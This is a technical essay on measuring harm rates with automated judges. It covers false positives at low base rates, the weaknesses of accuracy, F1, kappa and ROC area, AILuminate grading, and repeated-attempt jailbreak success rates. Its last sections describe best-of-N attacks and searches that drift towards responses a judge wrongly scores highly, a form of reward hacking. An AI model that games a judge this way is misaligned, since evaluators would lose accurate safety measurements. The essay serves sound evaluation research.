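A measured harm rate can be close to the true rate even if most of the flags are wrong. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, 45 of OpenAI Moderation's 58 flags were wrong, but it also missed 35 harmful responses. These errors nearly balanced, so it measured a rate of 5.6% against a true rate of 4.6%. An evaluator who compared only the two rates might think the judge was a little strict.

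OpenAI Moderation's measured harm rate matches the true rate only at its crossover, a true rate of 5.9%, and this experiment's true rate happened to be close to that. With the same judge, the measured rate would be 4.6% at a true rate of 0.5%, and about 16% at a true rate of 50%.

The errors also stop cancelling when we split the responses by model. This table rebuilds the flags for each model from the published counts and percentages:

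| | Llama-2 (520 responses) | Llama-3 (520 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human label | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| OpenAI Moderation flags | 18 (3.5%): 7 correct, 11 false | 40 (7.7%): 6 correct, 34 false |
| HarmBench classifier flags | 23 (4.4%): 17 correct, 6 false | 10 (1.9%): 10 correct, 0 false |

OpenAI Moderation understates harm for Llama-2 and overstates it for Llama-3, because it wrongly flagged 2.2% of Llama-2's safe responses and 6.9% of Llama-3's. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-2 look more harmful than Llama-3, because it caught 77% of Llama-2's harmful responses but only 38% of Llama-3's. Most of the Llama-3 responses it missed were fake news and fake reviews. The two judges therefore rank the models in opposite orders, although the human labels give them about the same harm rate. OpenAI Moderation's gap is statistically significant after correction for multiple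 comparisons, but this shows only that the judge treats the two models differently.

### Comparing two models with the same judge

Evaluators often accept that a judge's rates are inflated and argue that the inflation doesn't matter for comparisons, since it affects every model equally. Suppose it does, so that *s* and *f* are the same for models A and B. Subtracting one measured rate from the other removes *f*:

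*m*(A) − *m*(B) = *J* × (*θ*(A) − *θ*(B))

The measured difference has the right sign but is slightly too small. With *J* = 0.9, a true difference of 0.9 points appears as 0.81 points. The argument therefore holds for rankings and nearly holds for differences.

It doesn't hold for ratios, because *f* stays in both the numerator and the denominator:

*m*(A) / *m*(B) = (*f* + *Jθ*(A)) / (*f* + *Jθ*(B))

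If model A's true harm rate is 0.1% and model B's is 1%, A is 90% less harmful. With *f* = 2% and *J* = 0.9, the measured rates are 2.09% and 2.90%, a ratio of 0.72, so an evaluator would report that A is only 28% less harmful. The measured ratio gets closer to 1 as *f* grows relative to *Jθ*.

The shared floor can make an improvement look smaller than it is, which is safer than exaggerating it. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for steering audio-language models towards refusing harmful requests. A human check of 500 of its judge's verdicts found 43 false flags and 3 misses. The paper therefore argues that its attack success rates are upper bounds and that the method's benefit is, if anything, understated. The false flags made up 14% of the 314 safe responses, and all of them were refusals followed by harmless discussion of the topic. A method that produces more refusals might also produce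 more of these false flags, but that would understate its benefit further, so the argument still holds.

A comparison between models can go wrong when *J* differs between them. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which concerns correct answers to exam questions rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and applying a single correction to both produced a confident result in the wrong direction. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but a judge's raw verdicts put them 4.6 points apart with the wrong model ahead. A comparison is safe only if somebody has measured the judge's errors separately on each model's responses.

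### Testing AILuminate's grades

The AILuminate benchmark shows how much this can matter. Ghosh and colleagues describe a grading system that divides a model's measured harm rate by that of a reference system. The reference rate is the higher of the rates for the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and under 15 billion parameters. Only the Excellent grade has an absolute threshold.

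| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violating |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 up to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons tuned its benchmark's judge to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high false positive rate as a result, the opposite of Pinterest's choice. It wanted to reliably catch the rare violations of mostly safe models, but at a low base rate, misses have little effect on the measured violation rate. The official test has 12,000 private prompts, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. For a model with a true violation rate of 0.1%, about 12 responses would be violations. Missing all of them would lower the measured rate by 0.1 percentage points,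 whereas a 2% false positive rate would add about 240 false flags and raise it by 2 percentage points.

Ghosh and colleagues recognise that the judge probably counts too many violations. They argue that the reference system's score has the same bias, "substantially mitigating this effect's impact on grades". This shared-error argument is weakest when applied to ratios, as it is here. The next table tests it with the illustrative judge (*f* = 2%, *J* = 0.9) and a reference system whose true rate is 1% and measured rate is 2.9%.

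| True rate | Grade on true rates | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.00% | 0.69 | Good |
| 0.1% | Excellent | 2.09% | 0.72 | Good |
| 0.4% | Very Good | 2.36% | 0.81 | Good |
| 1% | Good | 2.90% | 1.00 | Good |
| 2% | Fair | 3.80% | 1.31 | Good |
| 3% | Poor | 4.70% | 1.62 | Fair |
| 8% | Poor | 9.20% | 3.17 | Poor |

Every model with a true rate below about 2.6% gets a Good, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes as the minimum acceptable level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot. A harmless model and one with twice the reference's harm rate would both get this grade. The models are in the right order, but the judge's errors have put most of the scale into one grade, which benefits the worse models.

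False positives can make the top two grades unreachable. A model can earn Excellent only if the judge wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of its safe responses, or about 12 on the official test. Very Good requires a measured rate of at most half the reference's, which is impossible if *f* is more than half of the reference's measured rate. With *f* = 2% and *J* = 0.9, this happens whenever the reference's true rate is below about 2.2%.

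AILuminate's actual judge can't be as bad as this example relative to its reference system, because some models earn Very Good. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several frontier models received Very Good or Good under normal use. If the false positive rate is the same for every model, it can be at most half of the reference's measured rate. False positives could still distort the results considerably. If they made up a third of the reference's measured rate, for example, a model with a quarter of the reference's true rate would get a ratio of 0.5 and only just earn Very Good. MLCommons keeps the make-up of its judge confidential so that developers can't use it to game the test. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's error band can span several grades.

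### How many prompts it takes to tell two models apart

False positives also make real differences harder to detect, even when the judge treats both models identically. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per model is

*n* = 7.85 × [*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) + *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)] / (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two measured rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

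Suppose two models have true harm rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. With a perfect judge, the measured rates would equal the true rates, and the formula gives about 2,900 prompts per model. With *f* = 2% and *J* = 0.9, the measured rates are 2.09% and 2.45%, and the formula gives about 27,000 prompts per model. The gap between the rates shrinks only from 0.40 to 0.36 points, so most of the increase comes from random variation between runs in the number of false flags, which far outnumber the correct ones.

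| Judge | Measured rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10% and 0.50% | 2,900 |
| *f* = 0%, *J* = 0.9 | 0.09% and 0.45% | 3,300 |
| *f* = 0.1%, *J* = 0.9 | 0.19% and 0.55% | 4,500 |
| *f* = 1%, *J* = 0.9 | 1.09% and 1.45% | 15,000 |
| *f* = 2%, *J* = 0.9 | 2.09% and 2.45% | 27,000 |

A judge that misses a tenth of the harmful responses adds only about 400 prompts to the number needed to detect the difference, whereas one that wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses adds more than 20,000. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would be plenty with a perfect judge, but with a 2% false positive rate, a test of that size would detect the difference a little less than half the time. A grade for a single hazard category is even less certain because it uses only that category's prompts.

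These figures are approximate because the formula is rough when the sample needed with a perfect judge would contain only about three expected harmful responses from the safer model. The formula also treats the two models' responses as independent, and pairing responses to the same prompts may reduce the number needed.

Harder prompts reduce the problem because they raise the true rate well above the floor. OpenAI estimated how often rare crisis conversations occur in ordinary use, and also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. An automated judge scored the updated GPT-5 as compliant 91% of the time and the previous version 77%. By the formula above, about 100 conversations per model would be enough to detect a gap that large.

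## Why accuracy, F1 and agreement scores hide the problem

Evaluators often justify using a judge by reporting a single score from a validation set, such as accuracy or F1. Most of these scores depend on the validation set's base rate as well as the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. A judge with a high score can therefore still be wrong about most of the responses it flags in a test set where harm is rare.

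### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all responses that the judge labels correctly, meaning the harmful ones it flags and the safe ones it leaves alone:

accuracy = *sθ* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *θ*)

When the base rate *θ* is low, the first term is close to zero, so accuracy nearly equals specificity. At a base rate of 0.5%, raising a judge's sensitivity from zero to 100% adds only half a percentage point to its accuracy.

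When harmful responses are rare, a judge that never flags anything can be very accurate. Of the 1,040 responses that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand, 992 were safe, so such a judge would be 95.4% accurate. OpenAI Moderation caught 13 of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 safe ones, which made it 92.3% accurate. ToxiGuardrail flagged three responses, all of them safe, and was 95.1% accurate.

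A judge is more accurate than one that never flags only if more than half of its flags are correct, because each correct flag adds one correct label and each false flag removes one. Half of the flags are false at a base rate of *f* / (*s* + *f*), and below that rate it would be more accurate to label every response harmless. At a true rate of 0.5%, all eight judges in the experiment would be less accurate than one that never flags.

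A validation set that is half harmful avoids this problem, since a judge that never flags anything is only 50% accurate on it. But accuracy on such a set is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so judges that make very different errors can have the same accuracy. The three judges below are illustrative.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy, half harmful | PPV, half harmful | PPV at a 0.5% base rate | Measured rate at a 0.5% base rate |
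|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | 95% | 92% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 92% | 2% | 95% | 98% | 19% | 2.5% |
| 90.1% | 0.1% | 95% | 99.9% | 82% | 0.6% |

Switching to another score on the same balanced set doesn't help much. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compared summary measures over many combinations of sensitivity and specificity. When half of the cases were positive, accuracy correlated at 0.99 or higher with both balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa.

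### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. In counts, it is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of harmful responses plus the number of flags. In the notation used here,

F1 = 2*sθ* / (*θ* + *m*)

where *m* is the measured harm rate. The safe responses that the judge correctly leaves alone don't appear in the formula, so a judge can't earn a high F1 by never flagging. Its F1 would be zero.

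F1 falls when harm is rare. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) kept a classifier's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 90% while reducing the share of positive cases from 50% to 0.1%. F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016, while accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. An F1 score from a validation set with many harmful responses therefore doesn't predict F1 on a test set with few.

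Validation sets are often enriched with harmful responses, which can inflate F1. A judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV equal to the base rate *θ*, so its F1 is 2*θ* / (1 + *θ*). That is 0.61 on a set that is 43.7% harmful and 1.0 on a set that is entirely harmful. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, used two sets with those proportions. It reports that broad classifiers with high flag rates score well on these sets in F1 and recall but have low precision on real user traffic. It concludes that a ranking of classifiers on one kind of data can't be carried over to the other.

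The traffic figures come from *Bielik Guard* by Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026). They quote an F1 of 0.939 for Llama Guard 3 at classifying responses in English. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of language models, and it flagged about 323 of them (10.8%). Human annotators applying Llama Guard's own definitions of harm found only 13.6% of those flags correct.

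Llama Guard wrongly flagged 9.3% of all the Polish prompts and about 2% of the safe responses in Wan and colleagues' English data. The figures aren't directly comparable because one is for prompts and the other for responses, but Llama Guard probably did worse in Polish. An F1 score on a test set enriched with harmful cases would hardly have revealed this. A judge with a false positive rate of 9.3% and a sensitivity of 90% still has an F1 of 0.90 when half of the cases are harmful.

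F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. The same OpenAI Moderation verdicts on Wan and colleagues' data give an F1 of 0.25 when "harmful" is the positive class and 0.96 when "safe" is. System cards usually report the share of safe responses, so someone could easily treat "safe" as the positive class without noticing the effect on F1.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Here, the raters are the judge and the human labeller. If *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of flags at random, then

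*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses. But nearly all responses were safe and the judge flagged few of them, so chance alone would have produced 90.3% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.21, so it reveals the failure that accuracy hides. A judge that never flags a response has a kappa of zero.

Kappa depends on the base rate about as much as F1 does. When harm is rare, kappa is roughly 2*Jθ* / (*θ* + *m*), where *J* is Youden's *J* (sensitivity minus false positive rate). This is F1 multiplied by *J* / *s*. In Baygin and colleagues' example, kappa fell from 0.700 to 0.014 as F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016. Many researchers nevertheless conclude that kappa is safe to use on imbalanced data. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026),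 a study of how chatbots respond to users with psychosis, preferred it to F1 for this reason.

This dependence leads to the prevalence paradox, in which two raters have high agreement but a low kappa. Baygin and colleagues compare two sets of 100 cases, each with 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.700 in the set where the two classes are about equally common and 0.318 in the set where 85 cases are positive.

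The paradox often appears when researchers check language-model judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested judges that look for boundary violations by AI coding agents. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on unauthorised file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes these scores mostly to the paradox and emphasises that raw agreement was high.

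In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edited test items passed. They agreed on 94 items, but their kappa was −0.02. One rater failed one item and the other failed a different five, so all 94 agreements were on items that both passed. The data therefore contain no evidence that the raters can consistently identify a bad item, though six failed items are too few to show that they can't.

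Some researchers replace kappa with measures that the paradox doesn't affect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. With two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one, so it has the same problem as accuracy. On Wan and colleagues' data, a judge that never flags a response would score 0.91 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1.

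### ROC area and precision-recall area

Some judges score each response instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and the evaluator flags responses that score above a chosen cutoff. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the judge's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. This area is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

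A precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity over the same cutoffs. Random scores give an area under this curve, or an average precision (a closely related measure), about equal to the base rate.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, so ROC area doesn't either, but precision-recall area does. When Baygin and colleagues cut the share of positive cases from 50% to 1% and kept the same score distributions, ROC area stayed at 0.866, while average precision, a measure of precision-recall area, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

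A judge that is nearly useless on rare harm can still have a high ROC area, because most of that area comes from cutoffs that no evaluator could use. If harm occurs in 0.5% of responses, a usable cutoff needs a false positive rate well below 1%. Rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) tested programs that search a worm's genome for a type of gene. The test data had 111 real genes and 13,444 decoys, a base rate of 0.8%. The program with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another program, with a ROC area of 0.772, had about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106.

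Because of results like this, many people believe that precision-recall area is always better for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They prove that ROC area gives every false positive the same weight, whereas precision-recall area gives more weight to false positives at high cutoffs, where the model flags few cases. Which measure is better depends on what the scores are for, and the rarity of the event alone doesn't determine it. They also used a language model to help review more than 1.5 million papers, and found that authors often make the claim without a citation or credit it to papers that don't argue for it.

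An evaluator who counts rare harm cares most about high cutoffs, so McDermott and colleagues' own analysis supports using precision-recall area for this purpose. But when they simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to maximise the precision-recall area for both groups together, the improvement went mostly to the group with the higher base rate. The other group's scores got worse in the more realistic version of the simulation. Tuning a judge this way could likewise improve it on common kinds of harm and neglect the rarest, which may be the most serious.

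Computing the area under a ROC or precision-recall curve requires a score for each response, and many judges don't provide one. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for safety classifiers, left out the area under the precision-recall curve because commercial services such as Azure Content Safety give only a verdict. Both areas also average over many cutoffs, while a published harm rate uses one.

### The case for balanced accuracy

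Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, give a four-step argument in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators should choose judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

1. Evaluators use judges to compare models, so the best judge is the one that best preserves the true differences between the models' harm rates.
2. Validation sets are usually imbalanced, because harmful responses are hard to collect. A good score shouldn't depend on that imbalance. It should also stay the same if "safe" becomes the positive class, and it should reflect errors on both classes.
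3. By the equation in the previous section, a judge multiplies the true difference between two models by *J*, so a higher *J* shrinks the difference less.
4. *J* meets the conditions in step 2 and is the multiplier in step 3, so evaluators should choose the judge with the highest *J*. Balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges identically and is easier to read.

Their first example compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them (8.3%) violations:

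| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Safe responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| PPV | 32% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Youden's *J* | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Accuracy and F1 favour Judge B, and balanced accuracy favours Judge A. Collot and colleagues take it that Judge A is the right choice.

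The paper also reports 100,000 simulated comparisons. Each had three judges, with sensitivities and false positive rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose measured violation rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy on a separate validation set found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The main text gives sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each, so the exact percentages are hard to check.

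### Why the argument fails when harm is rare

The equation in step 3 is correct, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. If a judge has the same error rates on both models and the evaluator can run unlimited prompts, any *J* above zero is enough to rank the models correctly. A higher *J* helps only because real tests are finite, and random variation can hide a small difference. So the amount of random variation matters too, and it differs between judges.

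With *n* prompts per model and two models whose measured rates are both close to *m*, the standard error of the difference is about √(2*m*(1 − *m*) / *n*). The expected difference is *J* times the true one. Dividing the second by the first shows that a judge's power to tell two models apart depends on

*J* / √(*m*(1 − *m*))

and the number of prompts needed is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) / *J*². A judge with many false positives has a high *m* even when harm is rare, and therefore a lot of random variation. The table compares two illustrative judges at a true harm rate of 1%. The prompts row uses the sample-size formula from the previous section, for telling apart two models with true rates of 0.75% and 1.25%.

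| | Cautious judge | Sensitive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Youden's *J* | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 92.5% |
| Measured rate | 0.7% | 10.9% |
| *J* / √(*m*(1 − *m*)) | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| PPV | 86% | 9% |
| Prompts per model | 12,000 | 84,000 |

The sensitive judge scores much higher on balanced accuracy, but the cautious one needs only about one-seventh as many prompts. The sensitive judge is the better choice only when the true rate of harmful responses is above about 17%.

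The same test gives a different result for Collot and colleagues' examples. At the first example's base rate of 8.3%, Judge A needs only about 2% fewer prompts than Judge B. Below a true rate of about 7%, Judge B needs fewer, and at 1% it needs about 10% fewer. These differences are small, and neither judge would be much use at 1%, where the PPV would be 5% for Judge A and 7% for Judge B.

The second example has a larger gap. Out of 1,000 responses, 200 of them positive, one judge caught 50 and wrongly flagged 20, while the other caught 40 and wrongly flagged none. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%. But the second needs about 25% fewer prompts at the example's base rate of 20%, and about a tenth as many as the first at a base rate of 1%. Its true false positive rate may not be zero, since it was tested on only 800 negative responses. If the rate were 0.37%, about the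 highest compatible with the data, the second judge would still need less than a third as many prompts as the first at a base rate of 1%.

The simulation didn't show this because it contained few cases where it matters. Only one simulated judge in 100 had a false positive rate below 1%. Half flagged safe responses more often than harmful ones, and choosing by *J* is a good way to avoid such judges. The models' average violation rate was about 25%, and only about one model in 12 was below 5%. Collot and colleagues repeated the simulation with violations as rare as 0.5% in the validation set, but the models being compared kept the same range of rates.

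Researchers in other fields have noticed that false positives matter more than false negatives when positives are rare. In *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005) studied research that compares the genes of people diagnosed with a disease and people without it. As the disease becomes rarer, the number of extra participants needed to make up for misdiagnosing healthy people grows without limit, while the number needed to make up for missing sick people shrinks to zero. In their Alzheimer's example, with a prevalence of 2%, misdiagnosing 1% of healthy people raised the number of patients needed from 486 to 921. Missing some of the real patients made almost no difference.

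*J* is a better guide when outcomes are common. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a clinical trial of 2,512 patients in which a program would read medical notes to detect an outcome expected in about a third of patients. With perfect detection, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, the detectable difference was under 10 points, which is consistent with dividing 5.4 by the program's *J* of 0.6 to get 9.

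The next table shows what this means for the eight judges in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Kappa is the published figure, and the other scores are calculated from the published counts at the experiment's base rate of 4.6%. The last column gives the projected number of prompts per model needed to tell a true harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, assuming the judges' error rates stay the same.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | *J* | Prompts per model |
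|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 98.4% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 97.9% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 23,000 |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 24,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 26,000 |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 97.0% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 37,000 |
| Refusal matching | 96.7% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 41,000 |
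| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 96.9% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 41,000 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 92.3% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 850,000 |
| Never flags | 95.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

An evaluator who chose by *J* would pick Llama Guard 3, which needs about 60% more prompts than the best judge. The HarmBench classifier has the second-lowest *J* of the eight judges but does slightly better than Llama Guard 3, because it wrongly flagged only six safe responses. The projections are rough, since each false positive rate is based on 6 to 45 false flags.

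Accuracy, F1 and kappa all rank the right judge first here, partly by luck and partly because harm was already uncommon in the validation set, which made accuracy close to specificity. But a judge that never flags anything would score higher on accuracy than OpenAI Moderation, even though, of the two, only OpenAI Moderation could detect a difference between two models.

Collot and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or a higher false positive rate, and they advise evaluators to look at the full table of errors as well. They assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it compares, which Fiedler's results on exam questions contradict.

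### What to report instead

A reader who knows a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate can calculate any of the scores above for any base rate. Those two rates can't be recovered from accuracy or F1, because many pairs of error rates give the same score. Formulas that correct a measured rate for judge error, such as the one Lee and colleagues propose, also need sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. Collot and colleagues object that two numbers make it harder to rank judges, since one judge may have the better sensitivity and another the better false positive rate. That is true, but in such cases the better judge depends on the base rate, so a ranking that ignores it will sometimes be wrong.

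Evaluators should also report the counts behind each rate and a confidence interval. For the GPT-4o judge with a yes-or-no verdict and stated criteria, a full report on Wan and colleagues' data could look like this:

| Quantity | Estimate | Counts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 39 of 48 | 68% to 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 8 of 992 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| PPV at a base rate of 0.5% | 34% | – | 21% to 50% |

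The interval for PPV accounts only for uncertainty in the false positive rate, which is the larger source of uncertainty when harm is rare. Based on this interval, at least half of the judge's flags would probably be false at this base rate, even though its accuracy is 98.4%.

Evaluators should state the base rate they used for PPV and choose it to match the test set. If nobody knows the true rate, they can report PPV for several plausible base rates up to the limit *m* / *s*.

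If a judge produces scores, its sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate is more useful than the area under either curve. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers safety classifiers for finance, healthcare and law, reports that its classifier catches 86.2% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. That is a strong result, but at a base rate of 0.5%, only about 30% of the flags would be correct. Testing a model as safe as those in recent system cards requires measuring the judge's sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

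Evaluators who compare models should report the judge's error rates and their intervals separately for each model, as Fiedler does. Most of the gap in *J* on the biology questions came from sensitivity. The judge accepted 74.6% of one model's correct answers and 98.8% of the other's, and the intervals don't overlap. Accuracy or balanced accuracy pooled over both models' answers would have hidden this difference.

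## Repeated attempts and the build-up of false positives

The calculations so far assume one response per prompt. Evaluators who measure success per prompt try each prompt *N* times and count it as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. They do this because a real attacker can keep trying, and a model that refuses once may comply on the fiftieth attempt. But each extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response by mistake.

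### The chance of at least one false flag

Suppose a model answers a prompt *N* times and every response is safe. The judge leaves each response unflagged with probability 1 − *f*. If its verdicts are independent, it leaves all of them unflagged with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

| False positive rate per response | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
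|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | about 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | about 100% | about 100% |

If a judge wrongly flags each safe response independently with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false positive in *N* safe responses is roughly *N* × *f* while *N* is much smaller than 1/*f*. It reaches about 63% when *N* equals 1/*f*. Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. To keep the success rate produced by false positives alone to 1% over that many attempts, a judge could wrongly flag only about one safe response in a million.

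In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100, refusal matching counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80% of them, and a language model with a scoring rubric on 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, though this was an informal check based on personal judgment.

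The test with one response per request could have missed the problem with refusal matching. If refusal matching flags 4% of responses, it has a 13% chance of flagging none in a test of 50 requests. With 100 attempts per request, it would flag at least one response for 98% of requests.

### Real successes level off while false ones keep growing

More attempts also find more real harm, so it matters whether true or false positives grow faster. In an illustrative set of 1,000 prompts, the model gives a harmful response 1% of the time on 100 prompts and never does on the other 900. The judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones.

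| Attempts per prompt | Prompts with a harmful response | Prompts with a flag | Flagged prompts with a correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 47% |
| 100 | 63 | 149 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 669 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The judge's PPV on individual responses is 47% in every row, but the measured success rate per prompt becomes less accurate as attempts increase. This is because real successes occur only on the 100 vulnerable prompts, while false flags eventually occur on all the others too. At 10,000 attempts, the measured rate is 100% and the true rate is 10%.

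### Where independence fails

The formula assumes the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on every prompt. In practice, its false flags probably cluster on certain prompts. OpenAI Moderation, for example, often flagged refusals to help with weapons, so it might flag many refusals to a prompt about bombs and almost none to a prompt about fraud.

When the judge's errors cluster on certain prompts, fewer prompts get a false flag than if the same average error rate applied to every prompt. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses on one prompt in ten and none on the rest, an average of 1%. After 100 attempts, about 10% of prompts have a false flag, whereas the formula with *f* = 1% gives 63%. If the attempts on each prompt are independent, the formula applied to the average rate gives an upper limit. This is because the chance of a flag rises more and more slowly as *f* increases,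 so the error-prone prompts raise the total by less than the others lower it.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences by assuming that each prompt has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of prompts with at least one success is then about 1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*), where *C* is a constant and *α* is smaller when more prompts have a chance close to zero. If the average chance is 1% and *α* is 0.4, the share is about 40% at 100 attempts and 89% at 10,000.

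With 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. But they counted any response the judge flagged as a success, so an accurate forecast of the measured rate includes the judge's false positives.

Because prompts also differ in how likely they are to succeed, the success rate for single attempts doesn't determine the rate for many. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. The judge flagged about 20% of single responses at most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one flag in 49 attempts rose with temperature. This happened because fewer prompts had a success chance near zero at higher temperatures.

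They also criticise an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own method as successful on a prompt if any of 392 responses succeeded, but the rival's rate came from one response per prompt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time.

### Searching for the judge's approval

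Some attacks also score each attempt with a judge and keep the highest-scoring response, or use the score to decide what to try next. The attempts are then not independent, and the formula no longer gives an upper limit, because the search can move towards responses that the judge wrongly scores highly.

Even just picking the highest-scoring response has this effect. A response can score highly because it is harmful or because the judge has overrated it, and the highest of many scores is more likely to be overrated, a problem known as the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that choosing the best of *n* responses becomes more vulnerable to the winner's curse as *n* grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the same problem for correct and incorrect answers. The outcome depends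 on which group has more responses at the very top of the score range, so more sampling can make the selected answer worse if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. By the same reasoning, a judge that scores safe responses low on average can still give its highest score to a safe one.

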